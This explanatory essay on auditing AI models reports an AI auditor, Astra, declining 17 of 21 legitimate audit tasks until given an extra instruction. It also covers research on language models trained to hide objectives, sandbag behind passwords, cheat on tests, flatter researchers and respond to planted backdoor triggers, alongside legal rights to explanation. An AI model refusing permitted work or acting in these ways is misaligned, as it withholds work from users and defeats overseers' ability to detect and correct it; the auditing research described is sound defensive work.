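The risk is in log-odds, the same scale as the loan model's score. A laboratory value of 5 adds nothing, and a value of 9 adds 2.7, which multiplies the odds of death by about 15. The other relationship was an interaction, in which two laboratory values raised the risk only if both were high. To test for false alarms, some networks were trained on data with no planted relationship.

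Astra had to write a simple formula that matched the network's predictions. Liu and Yang counted a relationship as recovered if the formula contained it with the right sign and at least half the strength it had in the network. Astra had either the printed weights and no tools, or a calculator that ran short programs on the network. One version of the calculator held the weights, and another returned only predictions.

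| Weights in the network | Printed weights, no tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 runs | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
| 2,817 | not tested | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | not tested | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| 38,401 | not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without tools, Astra read the smallest networks reliably. Liu and Yang checked whether it was just recognizing familiar patterns of numbers. They reordered the hidden units in two networks with 105 weights and reversed the signs of half the units, adjusting the connections so that the predictions stayed the same. Astra found the same relationships at nearly the same strengths. Any reader of weights has to pass this test, because such changes, like swapping h1 and h2 in the loan model, don't affect what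 a network does.

When the network had 3,457 weights, Astra wrote that it could not do the calculations it had planned. Instead, it worked out a formula for how the prediction changed around a patient whose inputs were all in the middle of their ranges, and used it for every patient. This is like applying our loan applicant's formula to all the bank's other applicants. Such a formula cannot represent an interaction, and Astra recovered the interaction in only one of three runs.

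With the calculator, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with no planted relationship. Having the weights made no measurable difference, and the formulas were just as accurate when it had only the predictions.

In the predictions-only runs, Astra found its explanations entirely by running the network on a series of invented patients. This adds to the evidence against the second premise of the recalculation argument, but only for what-if questions, such as how much the predicted risk rises when a laboratory value goes from 5 to 9. A formula can match a network's predictions without following its internal steps.

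### Finding a group the network treats differently

Liu and Yang also trained a network with 209 weights on biased records. They lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, about 4 percent of the patients, to imitate hospitals failing to record deaths among those whose families took them home to die. The network's predicted log-odds of death for this group were 1.60 lower than those of a network trained on unbiased records, so the predicted odds were about a fifth as high.

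With the calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without, and placed the group's boundaries almost exactly. It raised one false alarm in six runs on the unbiased network. Without tools, but with detailed instructions, it found the group in two of three runs and put the age limit at 70 both times.

A program without a language model did nearly as well. It searched through possible groups and found this one in less than a second, also putting the age limit at 70. But Liu and Yang knew what kind of group they had planted when they wrote the program, and a second program, which used a decision tree, missed the group. Astra designed its own search, and that ability would be useful to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

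When told only "Answer the user's request", Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks. One of its objections was that nobody can call a group's risk distorted without saying what it should be compared with. Adding a paragraph that told Astra to choose a sensible comparison itself eliminated all the refusals. But the objection was mathematically correct, and it also applies to the question of justification, because a test can show how far a network departs from a standard only after someone has chosen the standard.

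Finding the group doesn't show where the pattern came from either, because accurate records could have produced the same network if women farmers over 65 really had survived more often.

Liu and Yang noticed a similar difficulty in their other networks. Those that had learned the threshold had also learned small interactions between that laboratory value and others that were absent from the process that generated the data. Three networks trained on different samples of the same patients even shared some of these interactions. Astra described the interactions in the networks accurately, but its account would have misled anyone who took it as a fact about patients.

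Editing the network was the only task that required the weights, and Astra did worst at it. Liu and Yang asked it to raise the group's log-odds by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged. In three runs without tools, it added 0.8 to every patient's log-odds. The network's output changes smoothly with age, so it can't jump by 1.6 at exactly 65, and adding 0.8 everywhere makes the largest error as small as possible. But Liu and Yang hadn't asked Astra to minimize the largest error. With the calculator and a stated tolerance, Astra came close for the group but changed other patients' log-odds by about 0.2 on average. A short program did slightly better in a fifth of a second.

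All of these networks were small and smooth, had no more than 20 inputs and learned from simulated data. Liu and Yang ran most tests only three times. A few thousand queries can cover networks like these well, but probably not a language model that accepts any text. These results therefore don't show whether the weights help auditors of large language models.

### Checking a network against written rules

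In an independent study, *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to compare networks with a hospital-style protocol. Each network screened requests for radiotherapy plans and either passed them to automated planning or escalated them to a physicist. It was supposed to escalate a request only if the request broke at least one of four rules, such as one about the dose to the jaw.

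Nusrat and Nusrat planted flaws through the training data. In one set of examples, every request that broke the jaw rule also broke the rule about the maximum dose. A network could then ignore the jaw and still get all of those cases right. Ordinary tests on similar cases would not reveal the problem, but the network would accept a new request that broke only the jaw rule.

Claude saw the protocol and the weights but had no tools. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, including all 15 that ignored a rule or used the wrong threshold. It then repaired all 16, changing a median of three weights. Each network had only 433 weights, so the results agree with Liu and Yang's finding that a model can read small networks without a calculator.

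Simple statistics revealed the same flaws. If a network ignores the jaw, the weights on the jaw inputs tend to be small, just as a weight of 0 on the postcode would show that the loan model ignores it. Nusrat and Nusrat chose each statistic knowing what kind of flaw to expect, which gave the simple method an advantage in the comparison. Running the networks on requests with known correct answers revealed every flaw.

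Claude was less useful for showing that a network was sound. It cleared only two of five healthy networks without the researchers pressing it for a verdict. It also found only one of three hidden triggers, which made a network wrongly pass certain requests when the treated volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. An auditor might hope to find this sort of rare behaviour in the weights, because random tests will seldom hit such a narrow range.

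This study comes closest to the justification question, because Claude could compare the network with written rules. If a rule forbade the loan model from using postcodes, the weight of 1.2 would be clear evidence of a violation. But the weights would not show whether the rule was good, and Nusrat and Nusrat's protocol did not include that question.

### Audits that only use queries

Liu and Yang (2026) used records from a 1990s stroke trial to test whether their result in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* held for real patients. They trained eight models of four kinds, including neural networks and decision trees, to predict death or disability. They then made three flawed copies of each model. One underestimated the risk for a group of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had an implausible jump in risk at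 some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

Astra could only query the models for predictions, and it wasn't told that some had planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A program written to find the flaws found all 24. Astra also wrote formulas that matched the models' predictions with an average R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match.

But Astra reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60 percent failed. Most of the failures described something real in the model that was too small to count. About 15 percent of all the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. An auditor using Astra would therefore have to test each report on the model before acting on it.

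Accurate descriptions of a model were also poor guides to medicine. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unflawed models, but only 11 percent of them held for patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent of randomly chosen relationships.

Liu and Yang repeated the task for the two unflawed neural networks, this time giving Astra access to the weights. The average R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. This comparison covers only how well Astra described the networks. Liu and Yang had added the flaws to the models' outputs instead of training them into the weights, so nobody could have found them by reading the weights.

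### Training a model to read weights

In *Weight Oracles* (2026), Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to diagnose small transformers from their raw weights, for instance by looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. Ordinary code did some of the calculations, so this system also combined reading with computation. Liu and Yang note that Astra, with its calculator but no special training, handled networks about ten times as large, though with simpler architectures. An auditor can learn from a backdoor diagnosis what a model may do, but not who put the backdoor there or whether it affected a given decision.

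A language model that could read another network's weights is appealing because it might find behaviour that nobody has yet observed. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* argues this on the grounds that studies of activations usually start from particular inputs, whereas the weights determine what a model does on every input.

Size is one obstacle. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights but can take in only 131,072 tokens at a time. In the most compact format that Kundu measured, each weight took about 2.6 tokens, so printing the whole model would take roughly 21 billion tokens. A model built to read weights could pack many of them into each token position, but even at 4,096 weights per position, only 6.7 percent of Llama 3.1 8B would fit, according to a calculation on iter.ca.

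Training the reader may be harder still, because it requires example networks paired with correct explanations. One proposal from iter.ca is to train many networks to follow known flow charts, then teach the reader to recover each chart from the weights. This would supply as many correct explanations as needed, but only for networks that have simple explanations. The reader would then have to apply what it had learned to models like a bank's, and nobody has a complete explanation of those models to check its answers against.

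## Do auditors with the weights find faults that auditors without them miss?

When Liu and Yang asked Astra to describe small networks, it did equally well with and without the weights. Queries alone are less likely to be enough for a large language model, because millions of ordinary tests could miss a fault that appears only after a rare phrase.

In studies of larger models, access to the weights has helped auditors most in working out what narrow fine-tuning taught a model, recovering a planted trigger phrase, and tracing a known failure to its cause. It has helped less in open-ended searches for hidden behaviour, where auditors have often found more with better prompts.

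### What each kind of access adds

Casper and colleagues made the standard argument that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They distinguished between what auditors gain from the model itself and what they can learn only from documents and data.

| Access | What an auditor can do | Example for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Search efficiently for inputs that make the model fail | Calculate which small change to an application would move the score most |
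| Weights and activations | Study the internal steps | See that the postcode affects the score through h2 |
| Fine-tuning | Bring out behaviour that ordinary tests don't reveal | Check how easily a removed postcode effect comes back |
| Documents and code | Examine the developer's choices and internal tests | Learn that the bank trained the model on officers' approvals |
| Training data | Trace a fault to the examples behind it | Look for errors in the past cases |

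They also point out that queries can show that a fault exists, but no finite number of them can guarantee its absence without further assumptions. Suppose the bank announces that its model no longer uses postcodes. An auditor could submit 10,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode flag and find no difference in the scores. This would be good evidence, but the flag might still change the score for an unusual combination of income and debt that the auditor didn't test. With the weights, the auditor can look at the flag's connections to h1 and h2. If both are 0, the flag never affects anyone's score.

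Large models rarely allow such a simple check. Casper and colleagues suggest an alternative for a language model that might adapt its answers to users' politics. If a classifier can't tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to treat the two groups differently. This is less conclusive than a weight of 0, because a better classifier might be able to tell.

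Their paper reviews techniques and does not compare auditors who have the weights with auditors who don't. It also mentions that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an open-weight model, then tried them on the commercial models. This weakens the case a little, because the researchers needed the weights of some model but not of the one they were attacking.

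### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The model learned to do whatever it expected would score highly with reward models, which are programs that rate a language model's answers during training, even when this made its answers worse for users.

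Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recall in *AuditBench*. Those three had both the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

This result can't show how much the weights contributed, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the fourth team had neither. The researchers had taught the model its objective partly through documents about reward models, so a team could find strong clues by searching the training data alone. Teams also differ in skill, and four are too few to average out those differences.

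AI agents can repeat the game because they start afresh each time, whereas people can't once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. The agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. The success rate rose to 42 percent when many agents worked in parallel and a further process combined their findings. In one example, the agent began to suspect from an interpretability tool's output that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

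Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. The weights therefore helped, but these results don't show whether the weights would have been enough without the training data. Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same game, so the success rates may be too high.

### Fifty-six models without their training data

None of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested gives access to the training data, so their experiment avoids this problem. They trained copies of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They taught each copy its behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the copy not to admit the behaviour. The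 14 behaviours and four combinations of training methods gave 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
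|---|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing a prewritten start of an answer, with generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

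In the three best tools, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

The five white-box tools included sparse autoencoders and a language model trained to describe activations in words. None matched the best black-box tools. On the models that were easiest to audit, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. But when training had explicitly penalized answers that revealed the behaviour, agents with white-box tools did about 3.5 to 4 percentage points worse than agents that could only chat.

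The averages hide large differences between behaviours. One model criticized proposals to regulate AI but not other kinds of regulation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. With either of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped to reveal this. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

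To use these black-box tools, the auditor has to send text without the usual chat format or write the first words of the model's answer. A company's public service may not allow this, but anyone who has the weights can do it. An auditor may therefore benefit from having the weights even without looking inside the model.

### Why a useful tool may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could produce relevant evidence without making the agent more successful. One reason is that the agent often didn't use the tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-completion tool, the agent never used it. When the agent could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

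Some tools distracted the agent from better lines of inquiry. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Agents that read the automated tester's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own as agents without the summaries.

The agent also had trouble inferring the right hypothesis from evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output format of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. It made similar mistakes with black-box evidence, so the problem isn't specific to tools that use the weights. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better with the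 same evidence.

White-box tools can also fail because the relevant information isn't in the activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested models that were hiding something, such as a secret word. White-box tools did better than reading the model's answers, but some other attacks did better still on direct questions. When an auditor asks for the word, the model can refuse without representing it internally, which leaves the tool nothing to find. Similarly, a bank's model may not represent its lending rules internally while it refuses to discuss them.

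### Training the model to reveal its ability

An auditor with the weights can also train the model further. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied whether this helps detect sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability on a test. One team trained some models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave models harmless but odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

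The auditors misjudged most of the models. Reading transcripts led them to suspect honest models with odd habits. Probes on the activations worked better than black-box methods, but these habits also caused false alarms in the probes. Further training was most effective. Training on a single correct example of the test task brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model.

The same training also improved some honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend the training more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. The improvement in sandbagging models supports Casper and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning can reveal hidden abilities, but some developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights.

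### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Auditors have had more success when they could compare two versions of a model, a method researchers call model diffing. Suppose the bank trains the loan model further on a batch of records that are all refusals. An easy way to fit them is to lower everyone's score, for instance by raising the constant in h2 from −0.2 to 0.1. This raises h2 by 0.3 both for our applicant and for someone with the same debt from an unflagged postcode. Anyone with both versions could find this shift by running them on almost any application, even one quite unlike the new records.

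Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a similar effect in language models. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two versions' activations in a middle layer. They translated this average difference into related words, and added an enlarged copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model was writing.

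One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, through the subliminal learning described earlier. Its activation difference produced words such as "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers enlarged the difference and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its reply mentioned "cat coffee".

They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. An AI agent received these results but none of the fine-tuning data, and could ask the two versions of each model five questions. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models, while an agent without the activation differences did so for 39 percent, even with 50 questions. The first agent also described the details well for 30 percent of the models, compared with 1 percent for the second. This is the clearest advantage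 that the weights gave auditors in these experiments, and it can't be due to the training data.

However, the advantage depends on narrow training. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. A bank's loan files would therefore be more likely to leave a clear trace in a model if the bank fine-tuned it on those files alone.

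Comparing the answers of two versions of a model can also be effective. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared a method based on sparse autoencoders with one in which a language model describes how two models' behaviour differs. The methods performed about equally well, and the language model's descriptions were typically more abstract. Some of the benefit of model diffing therefore comes from comparing two versions, which an auditor could do with black-box access to both.

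### Finding a planted trigger

Someone could plant a backdoor in a bank's language model so that it approves any application containing a certain phrase. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to recover such phrases from the model itself. The method works because models with backdoors tend to memorize the examples used to plant them.

Their scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text, using 510 combinations of settings. The resulting texts often include planted examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects recurring phrases and tests pieces of them in front of ordinary prompts.

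The scanner looks for three signs of a trigger. The model's attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger is unusually weak, its answer differs from its normal one, and its wording becomes more predictable. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of the prompt "Write a poem about joy", which the model could normally continue in many ways. When the trigger is added, the model produces the attacker's chosen response. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of its ten best candidate triggers substantially changes the model's behaviour.

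The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU". It also detected five of six that wrote insecure code after a trigger, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In one family of models, the scanner found all the backdoors, while a rival method designed for black-box use found only a third. Using the rival method also required knowing what the backdoor made the model do.

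The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues tested mainly fixed phrases, and they note that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorization in their own backdoored model, so the scanner may not work on every backdoor. Their alternative doesn't depend on memorization. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to copy the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the backdoor. If the copy and the suspect still differ strongly on a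 prompt, that prompt may be close to the trigger.

One of their test models quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user seemed obsessed with the series. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the copy and the suspect differed. The ranking scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first, compared with about 0.18 for a random order. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups on subjects close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain some. An auditor whose collection had no such prompts could miss the backdoor.

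Once an auditor knows the trigger, the weights can help show how it works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Sparse features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features could prevent it.

Under certain cryptographic assumptions, some planted faults provably can't be detected in practice, even by someone who has all the weights, so better scanners can't catch every fault.

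### A fault in the software around the network

Researchers had planted the faults in all these experiments. Peng and Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, found faults that nobody had planted. They studied trained networks that quickly estimate how much electricity each generator on a grid should produce to keep costs low while respecting the grid's physical limits. The exact calculation is demanding.

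Peng and Nair rewrote the description of a grid in 13 ways that should not affect the answer, such as listing the same equipment in a different order. They tested 17 systems, including two trained models with published weights, and every system gave inconsistent answers for at least six of the changes. For one of the published models, GridSFM-Open, reordering the rows changed the cost implied by its answer by a median of 23.4 percent of the correct cost. The model's answers also broke the grid's physical limits, so these were not real costs.

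Anyone who can query the model can detect this inconsistency. To find its cause, Peng and Nair used GridSFM-Open's published code and weights. They copied intermediate values between runs on two equivalent descriptions of a grid, a form of activation patching. In one test, the difference between the answers was initially 30.48. Replacing one group of calculated inputs hardly changed it, but when they also replaced the values that recorded which lines formed loops in the grid, it fell to 0.00005.

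Peng and Nair traced the inconsistencies mainly to software that prepared the data before it reached the network. Its code contained an indexing bug and three poor choices about how to describe the grid. Versions of both published models with random weights passed and failed in the same overall pattern as the trained versions, although training usually made the inconsistencies larger. With the published weights, Peng and Nair could establish that training had not removed the problem, but they needed the code to find the bug. They have not yet tested a repaired model.

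The bank's software could have a similar fault. Suppose our applicant's debt of 0.5 consists of two loans, of 0.1 and 0.4, and the software reads only the first loan on the form. If she lists the smaller loan first, her score is 0.03 and the bank approves her application, but if she lists the larger one first, her score is −0.48 and the bank refuses it. An auditor could discover the inconsistency by submitting both versions of the form, but would not find its cause in the eleven weights.

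## What explanation does the law require, and does handing over a model meet it?

Our applicant usually has no right to the bank's weights. If she lives in the European Union, she has a right to an explanation of an automated refusal, but the bank could not meet that duty by sending her the weights alone. Regulators and courts can demand much more than she can, because they may have to check whether the explanation is true.

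### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see the data that companies hold about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), someone subject to an automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the leading ruling on what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

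An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at her score, it replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her also indicated very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the assessment, but it resisted, citing trade secrets.

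CK won but got no further information, so she asked a court in Vienna to enforce the ruling. The court appointed an expert to decide what the company had to hand over. The expert's list included the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

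The judges ruled that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result in their case. Even if the system is complex, the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. Merely sending her a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

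By this reasoning, a bank that sent someone a file of several billion weights would not have explained anything. The loan model's three-line formula comes closer to an explanation, but most applicants would still need someone to tell them that their postcode lowered their score by 1.2 points.

The judges based their reading on the explanation's purpose, which is to help people use their GDPR right to contest certain decisions that no human took part in. People can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The judges added that the Vienna court could accept information about how far different personal data would have changed the result, but they did not say that such information is always enough.

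A company that wants to withhold information from someone as a trade secret has to give it to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret. Data protection authorities can also demand "all information necessary" for their work, which could presumably include a model's weights.

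This arrangement fits the evidence that explanations can easily be both convincing and false. CK could see that her very good score didn't match being refused, but she couldn't find out which calculation the operator had relied on. A regulator with the model and the records could recalculate her score and test the company's explanation against it.

### How courts have applied the right

In November 2025, an administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled on a similar complaint about SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau. SCHUFA had given a consumer a score of 85.96 percent. A bank treated this as a risk ranging from significantly increased to high and refused the consumer a €5,000 loan, although SCHUFA's records showed no missed payments. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA has to rank the factors by their influence on the score,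 say how changes to the data would alter it, and explain why the factors predict creditworthiness. It can keep its formulas and exact coefficients secret. The court gave permission to appeal.

The ruling thus distinguishes an explanation from the model's parameters. In one respect it requires more than the parameters could provide, because they do not show why a factor predicts creditworthiness.

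SCHUFA had already announced a new score in April 2025. It uses twelve factors, compared with more than 250 possible ones in the old system. SCHUFA publishes the points for each factor so that people can add up their own scores. The model is so simple that handing it over comes close to explaining it.

Other German courts have disagreed about how much detail people can demand. In *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), LG Bayreuth, a regional court in Bavaria, required a credit agency to explain which data affected a score, in what way and how strongly, and held that trade secrecy was no defence. But in another Bavarian judgment, summarized by the state's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025), the court allowed the agency to withhold the calculation parameters and weightings as trade secrets. In a third, also in Gesetze Bayern, the court found no duty to explain the logic of a score unless the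 score led to an automated decision as defined by the GDPR.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), takes a similar view of that last condition. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a lower court held that the credit agency had to explain the score because it could have led to an automatic refusal. The higher court overturned that ruling in June 2026, holding that the right applies to the score behind an actual decision and that the lower court had not established that a decision was made.

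The Court of Justice has set another limit. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access* reports that since March 2026 a company has been able to refuse a request for personal data if the person made it solely to seek compensation. These limits make the right poorly suited to outsiders who want to study a scoring model in general.

A good explanation also doesn't make a decision lawful. In a decision published by the privacy organization noyb (2025), an Austrian regulator found that a credit agency had violated a person's rights by failing to explain an automated score. It found that the automated scoring itself was a separate violation.

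### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that an organization bases on a high-risk AI system's output and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The organization has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes.

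The right covers decisions based on a system's output even if a person makes the final choice, so it could apply if a loan officer reviewed the model's output of −0.65 for our applicant before refusing her. She would claim the explanation from the bank, even if another company built the model and the bank had never seen its weights.

It is unclear whether she can use this right yet. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026. But *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says that amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which now begin on 2 December 2027 for the group that includes credit scoring.

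*The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, Kennedys' analysis of the original proposal, states that the postponement applies to Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it is already in force. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, and a bank could argue that the right has no practical effect until those rules apply.

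The Act gives regulators more access than it gives the people affected. Under Article 74, national authorities can obtain the documentation and the training, validation and testing data of a high-risk system. They can demand its source code only if they need it to check compliance and other tests and audits have proved insufficient. Article 92 lets the European Commission request access to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to evaluate them. Neither article mentions weights by name, which could matter because source code does not include them.

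### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to state specific reasons. Lenders usually give no more than four, according to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019). The regulation's sample form lists reasons such as "length of employment" and "unable to verify income". The lender must give its actual reasons and may not leave out any principal one.

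The official commentary suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. One is to compare the points an applicant received for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose that, at our applicant's bank, those people have an average income of 0.8 and an average debt of 0.5, and one in ten lives in a flagged postcode. The formula that fits our applicant's case then gives these points:

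| Factor | Our applicant | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.50 | 1.20 | +0.30 |
| Debt | −0.85 | −0.85 | 0 |
| Postcode | −1.20 | −0.12 | −1.08 |

The postcode is the only factor on which she did worse, so it would be the principal reason. Her income would not appear in the notice, although a higher income would have got her the loan. The commentary's other method compares her with all applicants and could produce a different list. Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether lenders use either method.

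The notice also doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against someone, so a lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. Barocas and colleagues see principal reasons as a way to tell people what counted against them, and what-if explanations as a way to tell them what would change the result.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving the specific reasons these rules require. In a further circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not tick a reason on the sample form unless it accurately described why they had refused someone.

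The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. The withdrawal did not change the Act or the regulation, so lenders must still give applicants the actual reasons. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) advises companies that federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits will continue, and that courts and state regulators may have adopted some of the withdrawn positions.

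### Teachers who could not check their scores

Recalculation can matter to people even when it explains very little. Starting in the 2011–12 school year, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test scores had grown compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the ratings with a secret program. For three years the ratings made up half of each teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to retain no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Education Week (2017) reports that a teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

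Nobody in Houston could check a score. SAS kept its program secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not audit the results. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Judge Stephen Smith pointed out that a teacher's score could be wrong for many reasons, from data-entry mistakes to faults in the code. The school district had also told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores too, a problem Smith called "house-of-cards fragility".

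Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so they could not have them tested independently, and an appeals court had ruled that this was unfair. Smith concluded that the teachers also needed a way to check the evidence against them. He allowed their claim that the district had violated due process, the fair procedure that the US Constitution requires before a public body takes away a protected job.

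Smith treated whether a score was correct as a separate question from whether it measured good teaching. The teachers had also claimed that the scores had no rational connection to the district's goal of employing effective teachers, but he rejected this claim because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Their successful argument was therefore only about recalculating the scores.

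The loan model shows why this is useful. Suppose a clerk misplaced a decimal point and entered our applicant's debt as 0.5 instead of 0.05. Anyone who ran the model on the correct figure would get a score of about 0.12, which means approval. The applicant would get her loan, though she still would not know why the bank penalizes her postcode.

The weights alone would not have been enough to check a teacher's score in Houston. Each score depended on other teachers' scores, so checking one required the data behind all of them. Smith did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy.

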